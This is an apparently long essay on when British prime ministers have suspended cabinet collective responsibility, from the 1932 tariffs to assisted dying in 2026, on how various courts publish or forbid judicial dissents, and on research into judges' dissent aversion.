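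Michael English, a Labour backbencher, also objected to the restriction because ministers could now say things outside the Commons that they could not say in it, although MPs have a duty to speak their minds there. The Speaker declined to intervene in a party's arrangement for its own members. Wilson justified the restriction by saying that the dissenters of 1932 could be heard only in a parliamentary debate, whereas those of 1975 had a national campaign.

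It was also hard to enforce. Benn ran the industry department and Shore the trade department, so both had to answer questions on European business. Benn sometimes did so by quoting "the views of the Government on this issue", which made clear that they weren't his. Shore told MPs that when he spoke from the government's front bench he reflected its policy, except when he was clearly reflecting his own. Arthur Silkin, who compared the two agreements in 1977, pointed out that none of the 1932 dissenters had run a department involved in the dispute. He thought it potentially more significant that Wilson's dissenters all belonged to one party, because this made it acceptable for colleagues with the same manifesto to oppose each other in public.

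The agreement ended when the polls closed on 5 June, about eleven weeks after the government announced its recommendation. Voters chose to stay by roughly two to one. Within a week Wilson moved Benn from industry to energy, which most observers saw as a demotion.

In 1977 James Callaghan, Wilson's successor, suspended the rule again, on much vaguer terms. The EEC's members had agreed to hold direct elections to the European Assembly, now the European Parliament. Callaghan had no majority and depended on a pact with the Liberals, who wanted the elections, but several of his ministers did not. According to Benn's diary, he told the cabinet on 26 May that ministers would have a free vote on the elections bill. In June Margaret Thatcher, the leader of the opposition, asked him whether collective responsibility still applied, and he said that it should, "except in cases where I announce that it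 does not". Another MP asked whether dissenting ministers could sponsor groups that campaigned against the bill, and Callaghan called the question hypothetical. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of debates, a Conservative MP told Foot that his answers on the subject had been "extremely shifty".

In July six cabinet ministers and 25 other members of the government opposed the government's own bill. The bill passed its first main vote by 394 to 147 but went no further that session. Callaghan brought back a similar bill in the autumn and gave ministers less freedom to dissent. They had a free vote on the voting system but could oppose the bill's principle only by abstaining, as seven cabinet ministers did. In December MPs rejected the voting system that the government had recommended. The following month four cabinet ministers defied an instruction to support a motion limiting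 debate on the bill, and all four kept their posts.

### The coalition's list, 2010 to 2015

The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition made the next suspensions, and agreed most of them in its first month. Its programme, published in May 2010, listed five subjects on which the parties might take different positions. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Constitutional implications of coalition government* (2014) sets out the terms. The parties would jointly legislate for a referendum on the Alternative Vote, a system in which voters rank candidates, and then campaign as they liked. Liberal Democrats could "make the case for alternatives" to renewing Trident, Britain's nuclear missile system. One of their spokesmen could speak against the planning policy for new nuclear power stations, but their MPs would abstain on it. They could also abstain on university funding and on a tax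 allowance for married couples.

So on three of the five subjects Liberal Democrats could do no more than abstain, and their ministers did not always do even that. An exception for people who disagree is of little use to a minister whose department is carrying out the policy, as happened with tuition fees. According to *Collective Ministerial Responsibility in British Government* (Kippin and Pyper, 2021), the Liberal Democrats at first chose to abstain when a review led the government to propose much higher fees. But Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat in charge of universities, had helped to design the policy, and the vote looked close, so he and his party's other ministers defended the fees and voted for them.

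The referendum exception worked more or less as written. In 2011 David Cameron, the prime minister, led the campaign against the Alternative Vote, while Nick Clegg, his Liberal Democrat deputy, campaigned for it alongside the leader of the opposition. Voters rejected the change, and the coalition continued.

The coalition parties also split over constituency boundaries, a sixth subject that was not on the list. In the summer of 2012 Conservative backbenchers blocked a plan to make the House of Lords largely elected. Clegg said that the Conservatives had broken their side of the bargain, and announced that his party would vote against new constituency boundaries, which the coalition agreement promised and which Conservatives expected to help them. In January 2013 ministers from the two parties voted against each other on an amendment delaying the boundary review, and nobody resigned over it.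 Lord Strathclyde, who had just stood down as Conservative leader in the Lords, called it "a terrible and dirty trick". David Laws, a Liberal Democrat minister, answered that a party that abandons one serious commitment should expect consequences for the others.

It is still unclear whether Clegg had permission. According to a debate transcript reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013), the Conservative MP Christopher Chope had asked Cameron in writing when and why he had suspended the rule, and Cameron had declined to answer. In the debate, Chope read out a newspaper report in which Downing Street said that the two leaders had "recorded their agreement to set aside collective responsibility on this occasion", with the cabinet secretary as witness. The Lords committee nevertheless treated the vote as a departure without any formal agreement to differ, because the government had not decided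 on it collectively. Both accounts may be right, if the two leaders recorded a deal that the cabinet never decided on. When Chope challenged him, Clegg replied that collective responsibility cannot be enforced without a collective decision. But the coalition agreement was itself a collective decision, and it included the boundary review.

The committee recommended a stricter procedure, in which the whole cabinet would agree to any suspension, on a specific issue and ordinarily for a fixed period, under rules that the prime minister would set. One of its witnesses, Andrew Blick, warned that ministers could come to see suspension as an easier alternative to difficult policy discussions.

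### The referendum and the runway, 2016

Chope told the 2013 debate that Cameron had publicly said ministers could not vote to leave the European Union if he recommended staying. On 5 January 2016 Cameron announced that they could. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government compares his terms with Wilson's in *Collective cabinet responsibility and the EU referendum*. Both prime ministers kept ministers to the agreed line until the renegotiation was over, but only Cameron then let them dissent in Parliament as well as outside it. The rule still covered all European business other than whether to remain or leave. Ministers campaigning to leave could use their own political advisers but had no help from civil servants, who worked for the government's side until the final weeks of the campaign.

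The arrangement ran from the cabinet's decision on 20 February to the vote on 23 June. Iain Duncan Smith, a cabinet minister who was campaigning to leave, resigned in March but gave cuts to disability benefits as his reason. Voters chose to leave, Cameron resigned, and Theresa May restored the ordinary rule. Two days before the vote, Malone (2016) had predicted that ministers would probably go back to pretending to agree afterwards. They formally did, but Kippin and Pyper count 36 ministerial resignations over Brexit under May.

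May suspended the rule in October 2016, when her government backed a third runway at Heathrow airport. Ministers who had already spoken strongly against the runway, often because their constituents lived under the flight path, could restate their views if they asked her permission first, but they could not campaign against it. Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, who had promised to lie down in front of the bulldozers, was the best known of them.

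In *Loose bindings*, Haddon argued that the concession showed weakness. Earlier agreements to differ had dealt with tariffs and Europe or held a coalition together, but this was "simply an infrastructure decision" inside a single party. She thought May had probably acted because one or more ministers had threatened to resign, and losing Johnson so early would have hurt her. If a runway justified a suspension, ministers could expect one for each harder decision to come, and May would have missed a chance to unite her cabinet.

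Kippin and Pyper make the opposing case, though for exemptions in general. Governments contain people who disagree, voters know it, and a minister who pretends otherwise in an interview damages trust in politics more than one who admits it. They describe such exemptions as a safety valve and conclude that the convention survived the decade. They concede that the Commons finds it harder to hold a government to account as a unit when its members hold different positions. In May's case, the ministers concerned were also already on record, so she revealed very little that was secret.

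Later events do not settle the dispute. May's cabinet split badly, as Haddon feared, but over Brexit, which would have divided it regardless of Heathrow. The 2016 permission had let ministers restate their opinions but not act on them. When the Commons voted on Heathrow in June 2018, the government instructed its MPs to support the plan. Greg Hands, a trade minister, resigned so that he could vote against it, and Johnson missed the vote because he was in Afghanistan.

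### Assisted dying, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 a Labour backbencher, Kim Leadbeater, proposed a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives. Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, told ministers in a letter that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had set aside collective responsibility on the bill and any others on the subject (Case, 2024). "Ministers can vote, or not, however they wish," he wrote. But the government would stay neutral, so ministers should "exercise discretion and should not take part in the public debate". Ministers who were asked directly did not have to disown views they had already stated.

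*Assisted dying, Private Members' Bills and government neutrality*, a post on the constitutional law blog Public Law for Everyone, argues that Case had this backwards. Prime ministers normally suspend the rule so that ministers can speak, but he cited a suspension as the reason for keeping them quiet. It would have been more coherent to say that collective responsibility still applied and that ministers had to be neutral because neutrality was the government's policy. When the government was neutral on abortion in 1966, the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, assumed he could give his own opinion in the Commons. Several of Starmer's ministers evidently agreed with Jenkins. The health secretary made a number of significant interventions against Leadbeater's bill, and others joined in.

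The bill passed the Commons in June 2025 by 23 votes. In the House of Lords, peers proposed about 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time when the session ended in May 2026 (Today's Family Lawyer, 2026). Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced it again in June 2026.

By the time MPs debated it, Andy Burnham was prime minister. Although Case's letter covered later bills, Burnham sent ministers his own minute on 28 August. Much of it repeats the 2024 terms, but it adds that ministers could write to constituents about their earlier positions, and that if Parliament changed the law, carrying it out would be government policy. Burnham also told ministers to say nothing about "the implications of the Bill for their Department's responsibilities". This restriction may be a response to events in 2024, when the health secretary was criticised for asking officials to work out what the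 change would cost.

Under this restriction, a health minister could vote against the bill because she thought hospitals could not run the scheme safely, but could not tell MPs that this was her reason. Burnham had reasons for the restriction. MPs might mistake a health minister's warning for the government's view, and he wanted them to decide without feeling that ministers were steering them. MPs also had impact assessments by the health and justice departments, which the government published the same day. The UK government's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), the web page that collects them, describes them as taking no position on assisted dying. But the ministers responsible for those departments could not tell MPs whether they found the assessments convincing.

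MPs rejected the bill on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. According to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026), Burnham did not vote because he did not want to "unduly influence the debate". Some of the debate concerned the practical questions that ministers had to avoid. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, said that when he has to predict whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right."

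### The cases side by side

| Issue | Who granted it | What ministers could do | What they still could not do | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs, 1932 | MacDonald and his cabinet | Speak and vote against tariffs, in Parliament too | Oppose other policies | January to September 1932 | The three surviving dissenters resigned over Ottawa |
| EEC referendum, 1975 | Wilson and his cabinet | Campaign to leave | Speak against the policy in Parliament or on official business | March to June 1975 | Wilson dismissed Heffer; voters chose to stay |
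| European Assembly elections, 1977 | Callaghan | Oppose the first bill; vote freely on the voting system | Vote against the second bill's principle | May 1977 to early 1978 | MPs rejected the voting system the government wanted |
| Coalition's five exceptions | Cameron and Clegg | Campaign on the voting system; argue against Trident renewal; abstain on three subjects | Vote against the government on those three | 2010 to 2015 | Voters kept the old system; Liberal Democrat ministers voted for higher fees |
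| Constituency boundaries, 2013 | Clegg announced it; Cameron accepted it | Vote on opposite sides | No published limits | One bill | Parliament delayed the review; nobody resigned |
| EU referendum, 2016 | Cameron | Campaign to leave and say so in Parliament | Dissent on other EU business; use civil servants for the campaign | February to June 2016 | Voters chose to leave; Cameron resigned |
| Heathrow, 2016 | May | Restate an earlier objection, with permission | Campaign against the runway | October 2016 to the vote of June 2018, in effect | Hands resigned to vote against it |
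| Assisted dying, 2024 | Starmer, through Case | Vote or abstain; repeat earlier views if asked | Join the public debate | October 2024 to May 2026 | The bill ran out of time in the Lords |
| Assisted dying, 2026 | Burnham | The same, and write to constituents about earlier views | Join the public debate; discuss effects on their departments | August to September 2026 | MPs rejected the bill |

These make thirteen suspensions if the coalition's five exceptions are counted separately. Few of the sources support that figure. Gay and Powell (2004) list three agreements to differ, and the Lords committee lists the same three for the years before 2010. Haddon adds the 2016 referendum and classes the coalition's suspensions separately, as devices for holding two parties together. The Institute for Government's general guide mentions the coalition, the EU referendum and Heathrow, but nothing earlier.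 In 2013 Downing Street described the boundaries vote as the coalition's first suspension, although coalition ministers had campaigned against each other in a referendum two years earlier.

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. If a suspension requires a government policy for ministers to oppose, assisted dying doesn't count, because the government had no policy on it. Strictly, the Alternative Vote campaign doesn't count either, because the coalition had agreed to hold a referendum but had no agreed view on the answer. Chloe Smith, a Cabinet Office minister, told the 2013 debate that collective responsibility does not apply to matters of individual conscience, which would mean there was nothing to suspend on assisted dying. Case and Burnham nevertheless wrote that the prime minister had set collective responsibility aside. Callaghan's two bills are hard to classify because they combined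 a free vote on one question with permission to abstain on another. If free votes count, the total is far higher than thirteen and has to include the March 2019 vote on delaying Brexit.

### What the suspensions have in common

In most of these cases the prime minister was trying to contain a split he or she already knew about. MacDonald faced four resignations, and Wilson had a letter from three ministers. The coalition parties had published their differences in their manifestos, and Johnson had said he would lie down in front of bulldozers to stop a third runway at Heathrow. Assisted dying is a partial exception, since ministers differed as individuals and nobody was threatening to bring down the government. None of the thirteen suspensions is known to have revealed an objection that was new to the prime minister.

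Suspending the rule has a mixed record of holding governments together. It delayed a split in MacDonald's cabinet by eight months and kept Wilson's cabinet intact through a bitter campaign. It let Cameron's dissenters campaign without resigning, but he lost the referendum and resigned. Critics think suspension also encourages further rebellion. PoliticsHome's *Collective responsibility must be restored*, written during the Brexit votes, argued that free votes on collective policy make discipline harder to keep. These cases cannot test that claim, because prime ministers suspend the rule when discipline is already failing.

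The subjects are nearly all matters of party doctrine, constitutional principle or conscience. Nuclear power and Trident come closest to technical risk, but the Liberal Democrats' exceptions there followed from long-held party positions, not new findings about safety. Opposition to the Heathrow runway drew on measurable harms, noise and pollution, but May's concession covered only ministers who had already publicly committed to opposing it, so a minister who changed her mind after reading the evidence on air quality would not have qualified. Practical dangers were central to the debate on assisted dying, but the 2026 terms kept ministers from discussing those dangers in particular.

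One reasonable explanation is that a government can live with opposing views on matters of conscience, since two people can disagree about them indefinitely without either being mistaken about a fact. If a minister says that a policy will injure people, either she is right and the policy should change, or she is wrong and colleagues will want to show it. It is awkward for everyone if she keeps saying so in public while the policy proceeds. Governments have other channels for such warnings, including the written instructions that accounting officers can demand. But a cabinet minister with a technical objection has no comparable procedure, and Robin Cook's doubts about Iraq's weapons in 2003 reached the public only when he resigned.

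Formally, as Callaghan said, the rule applies unless the prime minister announces that it does not. In 2004 Tony Blair, who had promised a referendum on the European constitution, told Benn that it would be "peculiar" for ministers to campaign against the constitution, refusing in advance what Wilson had allowed. Cameron first refused a suspension and later agreed to one. The Lords committee wanted the whole cabinet to decide, which would constrain a prime minister more but would still give a minority of ministers no right to a suspension.

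Permission to dissent depends a good deal on how much damage a minister could do by leaving. The dissenters of 1932 negotiated their terms, and Clegg announced his five months before Cameron accepted them. Chope thought a refusal would probably have ended the coalition. Haddon argues more generally that how strictly the convention applies reveals more about a prime minister's control of the party than about the constitution. Heffer, who could do no such damage by leaving, lost his job over one speech. Wilson could not easily spare Benn, who spent the same spring reading out government answers that everyone knew he did not believe and was still in the cabinet when Labour lost office in 1979.

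## How courts publish or forbid dissenting opinions

Judges on many courts can publish dissenting opinions without permission and keep working with the same colleagues, whereas British ministers need the prime minister's permission to disagree in public. Other courts forbid dissenting opinions, and several have changed their rules after long arguments about how published dissent affects a court's authority.

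### How judges make a dissent

Only the nine justices of the US Supreme Court may be in the room when they decide cases. According to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, they shake hands, and then each gives a view of the case without interruption, starting with the chief justice and continuing in order of seniority. They vote in the same order. Judges on the UK Supreme Court speak in reverse order, starting with the most junior, so that the senior judges' opinions don't sway the rest.

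After the vote, the chief justice chooses who writes the court's opinion if the chief is in the majority. Otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The most senior dissenter can choose who writes for the losing side. Justice William Brennan introduced that practice in the late 1980s, according to EBSCO's *Writing of Supreme Court opinions*, and before then dissenters wrote whatever they liked. Any justice may still write separately.

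The conference vote is provisional. Both sides circulate drafts, and colleagues reply with memos saying whether they will join. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works* records that Brennan once went through ten printed drafts before the court approved one, and that he called it "a common experience that dissents change votes". He added that a dissent sometimes wins enough votes to become the majority opinion, which U.S. Courts describes as rare and confined to close cases. A draft majority opinion can also become a dissent. In 1992 Chief Justice William Rehnquist drafted what he expected to be the majority opinion in an abortion case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, but Justice Anthony Kennedy changed sides and Rehnquist had to publish his view as a partial dissent. The documents became public in 2004 with another justice's papers.

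The other judges hear a dissenter's arguments before the decision is final. The author of the majority opinion has a practical reason to answer a strong draft dissent, because doing so may keep a wavering colleague in the majority. The court then publishes all the opinions together.

Donald Nicholls, a former law lord, writes in *Foreword by Lord Nicholls of Birkenhead* that dissenting judgments "have no legal effect in the cases in which they are given". The court's ruling usually binds the dissenter in later cases too. In 1961 Britain's highest court held that "conspiracy to corrupt public morals" was a crime. Lord Reid dissented because he thought only Parliament should create such offences. When the question came back to him eleven years later, he said he still believed the 1961 decision was wrong, but that it had to stand until Parliament changed it.

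After the US Supreme Court upheld the death penalty in 1976, Justices Brennan and Thurgood Marshall voted against every death sentence that came before them until they retired. The other justices outvoted them, and executions went ahead.

### One opinion or several

English appeal judges traditionally each gave their own reasons, and lawyers worked out what the majority had in common. In *Judgment writing in the Supreme Court*, Lady Hale, a former president of that court, repeats Lord Reid's case for this custom in the House of Lords, the highest British court until 2009. Reid argued that a reader who compares several judgments can tell the principle from the illustrations, whereas lawyers may treat the words of a single judgment like an Act of Parliament. Hale thought that lawyers treated judgments this way however many there were.

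Law lords in the 1940s could write separate opinions, but they refrained from dissenting unless a case was particularly important, according to *Judicial Courage and the Decorum of Dissent* (Kiefel, 2017), a lecture by the then chief justice of Australia. They feared that open disagreement would weaken the court's authority.

The US Supreme Court also began with separate opinions. John Marshall, who became chief justice in 1801, persuaded his colleagues to issue a single opinion of the court, and wrote many of them himself. The court was young and weak, and he wanted it to speak with one voice to the president and the states. Thomas Jefferson, the president for Marshall's first eight years, loathed the practice. In 1820 he complained that judges "huddled up" an opinion in private, perhaps by a majority of one, and delivered it as if it were unanimous. He wanted each judge to write, so that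 the public could see who was responsible. William Johnson, whom Jefferson had appointed, told him that after an early disagreement he had heard nothing but lectures on "the indecency of judges cutting at each other". Marshall had changed the custom but never banned dissent, so Johnson kept dissenting. In 1958 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, argued that disagreement "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends.

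The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which was the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire and still serves 29 jurisdictions, banned dissenting opinions. *Same Law* (Rose, 2026) traces the rule to an order of 1627, which formalised the convention that the judges gave one opinion and kept their deliberations secret under their oath. Formally they were advising the monarch, and like George II's ministers, they all had to give the same advice. In 1878 one of the judges, Sir Fitzroy Kelly, was outvoted in a case about church affairs, and the *Church Times* printed his opinion that the judgment was "iniquitous" and rested on policy, not law. A new order promptly forbade both dissents and separate concurring opinions.

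A minister of justice defended the ban in a 1913 parliamentary paper, now held by the National Library of New Zealand. He wrote that a dissent had no material value to the parties because it did not change the result, and that the lasting benefit to everyone else came from decisions on serious questions of law. The judges gained the right to publish dissents in 1966, largely through the efforts of Sir Garfield Barwick, the chief justice of Australia, but they rarely use it.

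English criminal appeals still normally produce one judgment. The statutory section *Form of judgment of court of criminal division* requires the presiding judge, or a colleague of his or her choice, to deliver it, unless the presiding judge allows separate judgments on a question of law. The section contains no reason for the rule, but the usual defence is that a prisoner whose appeal has failed should not hear that one of the three judges thought the conviction unsafe. The rule protects confidence in the verdict, but it also deprives the prisoner's lawyers of information that would help them if new evidence turned up.

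In 1940 Ireland's Supreme Court upheld a bill that let the government detain suspects without trial, and the chief justice announced this as the decision of a majority. Éamon de Valera's government did not want a known split to leave such a law in doubt. A constitutional amendment in 1941 therefore required one judge to pronounce the court's decision on whether a law was valid, and barred anyone from disclosing that another opinion existed. In 2013 voters approved an amendment that removed the rule for most cases. The rule still applies when the president asks the court to check a bill before signing it. A law that passes this check cannot be challenged later, so a dissent might cast doubt on it, but no later court could act on that doubt.

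Germany's Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, at first followed the ordinary German rule that judges' votes are secret. The rule came under strain in 1966, when the judges split four to four over a police search of the magazine *Der Spiegel* and printed the reasoning of both sides. In December 1970 parliament gave the judges the right to publish dissents. Supporters argued that the court ruled on contested political questions and that citizens should see the arguments on both sides. Three judges used the right almost at once in a case about telephone tapping.

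At the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments, any judge who disagrees with a judgment may attach an opinion. The European Convention on Human Rights grants this right in nearly the same words as the statute of the International Court of Justice, where dissents were already familiar. The founders of the EU Court of Justice considered allowing dissents but decided against it. Maurice Lagrange, the French negotiator who drafted the court's original statute, recalled that the Dutch delegation raised the possibility late in the talks of 1950 and 1951. After the refusal, he said, the French proposed a new official, the advocate general, as "a sort of compensation". The advocate general reads the written arguments and publishes a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, so the public gets a second legal view of the case but not a response to the judgment.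 The judges do not reveal who disagreed or how many did.

The New Law Journal reports that Lord Neuberger, a president of the UK Supreme Court, said compulsory unanimity at the EU court in Luxembourg can produce judgments that are "incomprehensible", that contradict themselves or that do not answer the question. He was hardly neutral, since he led a court that publishes dissents, but one British case supports him. *Dissenting judgments* (Kerr, 2012) recounts the case of Declan O'Byrne, who as a baby in 1992 received a vaccine that he later blamed for brain damage. His lawyers sued a British company, but its French parent turned out to have made the vaccine. English judges asked the EU court about replacing one defendant with the other, then disagreed about what a line in its answer meant. Lord Rodger read it differently from the trial judge, the Court of Appeal and all his fellow law lords.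 The law lords asked the EU court again, and *Why we allow dissent* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) says events proved him right. A dissent published with the first answer might have shown which reading the EU judges had meant to reject.

### The judicial trilemma

A different explanation for the EU court's secrecy is based on how its judges keep their jobs. In *The Judicial Trilemma*, Dunoff and Pollack (2017) argue that the designers of an international court want independence, accountability and transparency, but can maximise at most two. Independence means judges decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means somebody outside can check them, mainly by refusing to reappoint them. Transparency means outsiders can identify each judge's position through votes and signed opinions.

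A judge whose term ends next year may hear a case against the government that will decide whether to nominate her again. If her vote is public, she has a reason to fear voting against that government. The court's designers can remove that reason by hiding her vote or giving her a single term. Otherwise, they have to rely on her character. Dunoff and Pollack argue that combining public votes with renewable terms poses a systemic threat, but they do not say that judges in this position give in. They accept that their argument would fail if judges did not care about reappointment. They drew on interviews with thirteen serving judges, six former judges and court officials at four international courts, and do not present these as a representative sample.

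The trilemma concerns international courts, but the terms of national judges provide a useful comparison.

| Court | Can a judge publish a dissent? | How long judges serve |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Yes | For life |
| Privy Council | Yes, since 1966 | Mostly until a fixed retirement age |
| English criminal appeals | Normally no | Until a fixed retirement age |
| Irish Supreme Court | Yes, except on bills the president refers | Until a fixed retirement age |
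| German Constitutional Court | Yes, since 1970 | One term of up to twelve years |
| European Court of Human Rights | Yes | One nine-year term since 2010; renewable terms before |
| International Court of Justice | Yes | Nine years, renewable |
| EU Court of Justice | No | Six years, renewable |
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body (inactive since 2019) | Only anonymously | Four years, renewable once |

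The German reform fits the theory well. The 1970 act that allowed dissents also gave every judge a single term without re-election. The European Court of Human Rights published dissents for decades while its judges needed their governments' support for another term. When its member states switched to single terms in 2010, they said they wanted to strengthen the judges' independence. In the negotiations to create the EU court, the Belgian negotiator Fernand Muûls asked for nine-year terms and protested that the French plan for renewable six-year terms would make judges dependent on ministers. The French plan prevailed, and secrecy became the judges' main protection.

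Secret votes protect judges only partly, because a government can still see the result. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, and objected to rulings by panels on which he had sat. It did not need to know how he had voted. In Iowa, voters periodically decide whether each judge stays. The state's supreme court unanimously allowed same-sex marriage in 2009, and the next year voters removed all three justices on the ballot. Secret votes would not have protected them, because the decision was unanimous. The justice who had written the opinion was not on the ballot until 2016, when he kept his seat.

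Secure tenure does not always protect judges. In *The Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, Guim (2017) argues that it can give governments more reason to remove them. A government that dislikes a judge with two years left can wait, but removing one who would otherwise serve for life may be worth the political damage. In December 2004, Ecuador's Congress dismissed almost the whole Supreme Court, whose judges served indefinite terms.

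The trilemma also omits a value that judges often mention, the collective authority of the institution. Gleider Hernández suggests adding it as a fourth corner, according to the summary of his reply in de Búrca's *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (2017). The practice of national courts supports him. Marshall's colleagues had life tenure, and English and Irish judges keep their posts until retirement, so none of them needed a joint opinion to protect their jobs. They presented a united front to protect the ruling, and secure tenure does not remove that reason for secrecy.

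### Lord Atkin's dissent

Robert Liversidge was the alias of Jack Perlzweig, a British businessman of Russian Jewish descent. In May 1940, while he was a volunteer officer in the Royal Air Force, the authorities detained him in Brixton prison under a wartime regulation that let the home secretary hold anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile origins or associations. Liversidge sued and asked for the grounds for his detention. Sir John Anderson, the home secretary, swore that he believed Liversidge was such a person and refused to give details.

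The law lords heard *Liversidge v Anderson* over four days in September 1941 and ruled for the government on 3 November by four to one. The question was whether there had to be a reasonable cause or whether the minister's sincere belief in one was enough. Viscount Maugham, who presided, held that no court could control a discretion of this kind. Lord Macmillan added that when the life of the nation was at stake, judges could accept a reading of the words that they would resist in peacetime.

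Lord Atkin accepted that Parliament could give a minister unlimited power to detain people, but denied that these words did so. The regulation's first version had given the home secretary absolute discretion to detain people if he was "satisfied" about them. After MPs objected, the government replaced this with the phrase about reasonable cause. On the majority's reading, the change had achieved nothing. Atkin said the whole question was whether "if a man has" can mean "if a man thinks he has". He compared his colleagues' method to that of Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose, and called judges who reasoned this way "more executive minded than the executive".

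Lord Simon, the lord chancellor, had not sat on the case but heard about Atkin's Humpty Dumpty joke before the judgment came out. According to Kiefel, he wrote to ask Atkin to drop it. Atkin replied that he had destroyed the majority's view on every legal ground and that it seemed fair "to conclude with a dose of ridicule". The other law lords could not dismiss him, but they retaliated by refusing to speak to him or eat lunch with him for a considerable time.

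Atkin also got little response from the other law lords. Maugham told the Lords on 19 November that the judges' printed speeches had come in slowly and that Atkin's was the last to reach him (Hansard, 1941). The law lords circulated drafts, as American justices do, but Atkin's arrived too late for the others to debate it.

The dissent made the case famous but did nothing for Liversidge. Maugham's speech ended with an order that Liversidge pay the home secretary's costs, though Green (2021), in *In this country amid the clash of arms*, says it is unclear whether the order took effect. According to *Liversidge v. Anderson in Retrospect*, Atkin's language ensured national coverage the next morning. The Spectator (1941) pointed out that although the highest court had settled what the law was, Atkin's argument now mattered to laymen, because the public and Parliament could still decide what the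 law ought to be. They left the regulation alone. Two of the leading legal scholars of the day, Sir William Holdsworth and Arthur Goodhart, thought the majority had been right.

Atkin died in 1944, before courts began to move away from the majority's reasoning. In 1950 the Privy Council, which still allowed no dissents of its own, interpreted a rule in Ceylon that let an official cancel a textile dealer's licence if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" the dealer unfit. It held that the grounds had to exist and treated the 1941 decision as peculiar to its circumstances. In 1979, in a case about a tax raid, Lord Diplock said that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong" and that Atkin was right.

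### Which dissents people remember

Lawyers call a dissent great when later courts adopt it, and they seldom reread the others. Nicholls wrote his foreword for a book about nineteen leading cases known for strong dissents, and Australian scholars have published their own collection. These books show that a lone judge can be right, but not how often, because nobody compiles the dissents that were wrong.

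Kiefel gives the example of Sir John Latham, chief justice of the High Court of Australia. In 1951 the court struck down a law banning the Communist Party. Latham, like Atkin, dissented alone, and would have let the ban stand. One writer called his opinion "vehement", but people now praise the majority, who had defied the government at the height of the Cold War. Kiefel also doubts that dissenting takes much courage or that dissenters need to use ridicule. Sir Ninian Stephen wrote a courteous dissent in 1973, and the same court adopted it sixteen years later.

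A dissent that later becomes the majority view can be rejected again. In 2003 the Privy Council decided by three to two that Trinidad's constitution did not protect its mandatory death penalty for murder. In 2004, a few months later, nine judges reconsidered the question in appeals from Trinidad and Barbados. They ruled five to four the other way, adopting the view of the two judges who had dissented in 2003. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, which had replaced the Privy Council as the final court for Barbados, held the mandatory death penalty there unconstitutional, the result the four dissenters had wanted in 2004. The Privy Council reconsidered the matter for Trinidad in 2022 and left its 2004 decision in place.

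## What published votes show: judges, central bankers and company directors

The story of a vindicated dissenter like Lord Atkin doesn't show how many other judges have disagreed with a ruling and signed it anyway. Researchers have tried to find out by studying bodies that must publish their members' votes, including American federal courts, central banks and the boards of Chinese listed companies. Because a published vote can be insincere, the most useful studies compare it with other evidence, such as what the same people had just said in private.

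### Dissent aversion

Panels of three judges decide most cases in the US federal courts of appeals. The judges hold office for life and can publish dissents, but they seldom do. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) sampled 1,025 published appeals decisions from 1989 to 1991 and found dissenting opinions in just under 8% of them. The figure for the US Supreme Court was about 60%.

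Epstein and colleagues, one of whom, Richard Posner, was himself an appeals judge, think that judges often disagree without dissenting, contrary to the traditional view among lawyers that a judge dissents when she disagrees. They call this dissent aversion and explain it by the drawbacks and benefits of dissenting. Writing a dissent takes time that the judge isn't obliged to spend. It also makes work for the judge who wrote the majority opinion, who has to deal with the criticism and may be harder to win over in the next case. In return, the dissenter may influence later law or simply enjoy having spoken.

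Even mild dissent aversion can hide most of the disagreement on a court. On a court with five Republican appointees and seven Democratic ones, a Republican appointee will sit with two Democratic appointees in about 38% of her cases. If she disagrees with them in 40% of those cases, and publishes a dissent one time in four when she disagrees, she dissents in 3.8% of all her cases, although she thought the result wrong in about 15%. A judge's votes can also be a misleading guide to her views. In the model, a Democratic appointee who never dissents, on a court with one other Democratic appointee and ten Republican ones, votes for the conservative side 63% of the time, although her own views would favour it only 30% of the time.

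Epstein and colleagues measured the burden of a dissent by counting the words in majority opinions. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions ran to about 3,400 words without a dissent. Those with a dissent were about 1,400 words longer, after adjusting for the court's caseload, the type of case and whether the judges were reversing a lower court. Hard cases attract both long opinions and dissents, and these adjustments can only partly separate the effect of the dissent from that of the case's difficulty. The Supreme Court figures are stronger evidence. Across 446 decisions, one dissenting opinion made little difference to the length of the majority opinion unless the majority mentioned it, in which case the majority opinion was about 1,000 words longer. Some of the extra length is presumably the majority's answer to the dissent.

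The rewards of dissenting look small. Other judges on the same court never cited 72 of the 80 appeals dissents in the sample. Later Supreme Court opinions never cited 175 of 206 dissents that were the only dissent in their case. A dissent did seem to help the losing party reach the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear 9% of appeals with a dissent in the lower court and 1.7% of those without one. Epstein and colleagues count this as a small benefit because the court takes so few cases either way, but the losing party's chance of review was about five times as high when there was a dissent.

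Citations also miss the dissents that worked, because those were never published. Justice Brennan observed that drafts can change votes, and the mere threat of a dissent may persuade a colleague who cares less to give way or narrow the ruling. Epstein and colleagues even suggest that published dissents are usually mistakes by judges who lacked the means to embarrass the majority into giving way.

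### Workload and small courts

The theory predicts fewer dissents where judges are busier, and fewer on small courts, where the same judges sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. Data from the 12 regional appeals courts between 1990 and 2006 fit both predictions. Courts with 10% more cases per judge had dissent rates about 7% lower, and courts with 10% more judges had rates about 6.5% higher.

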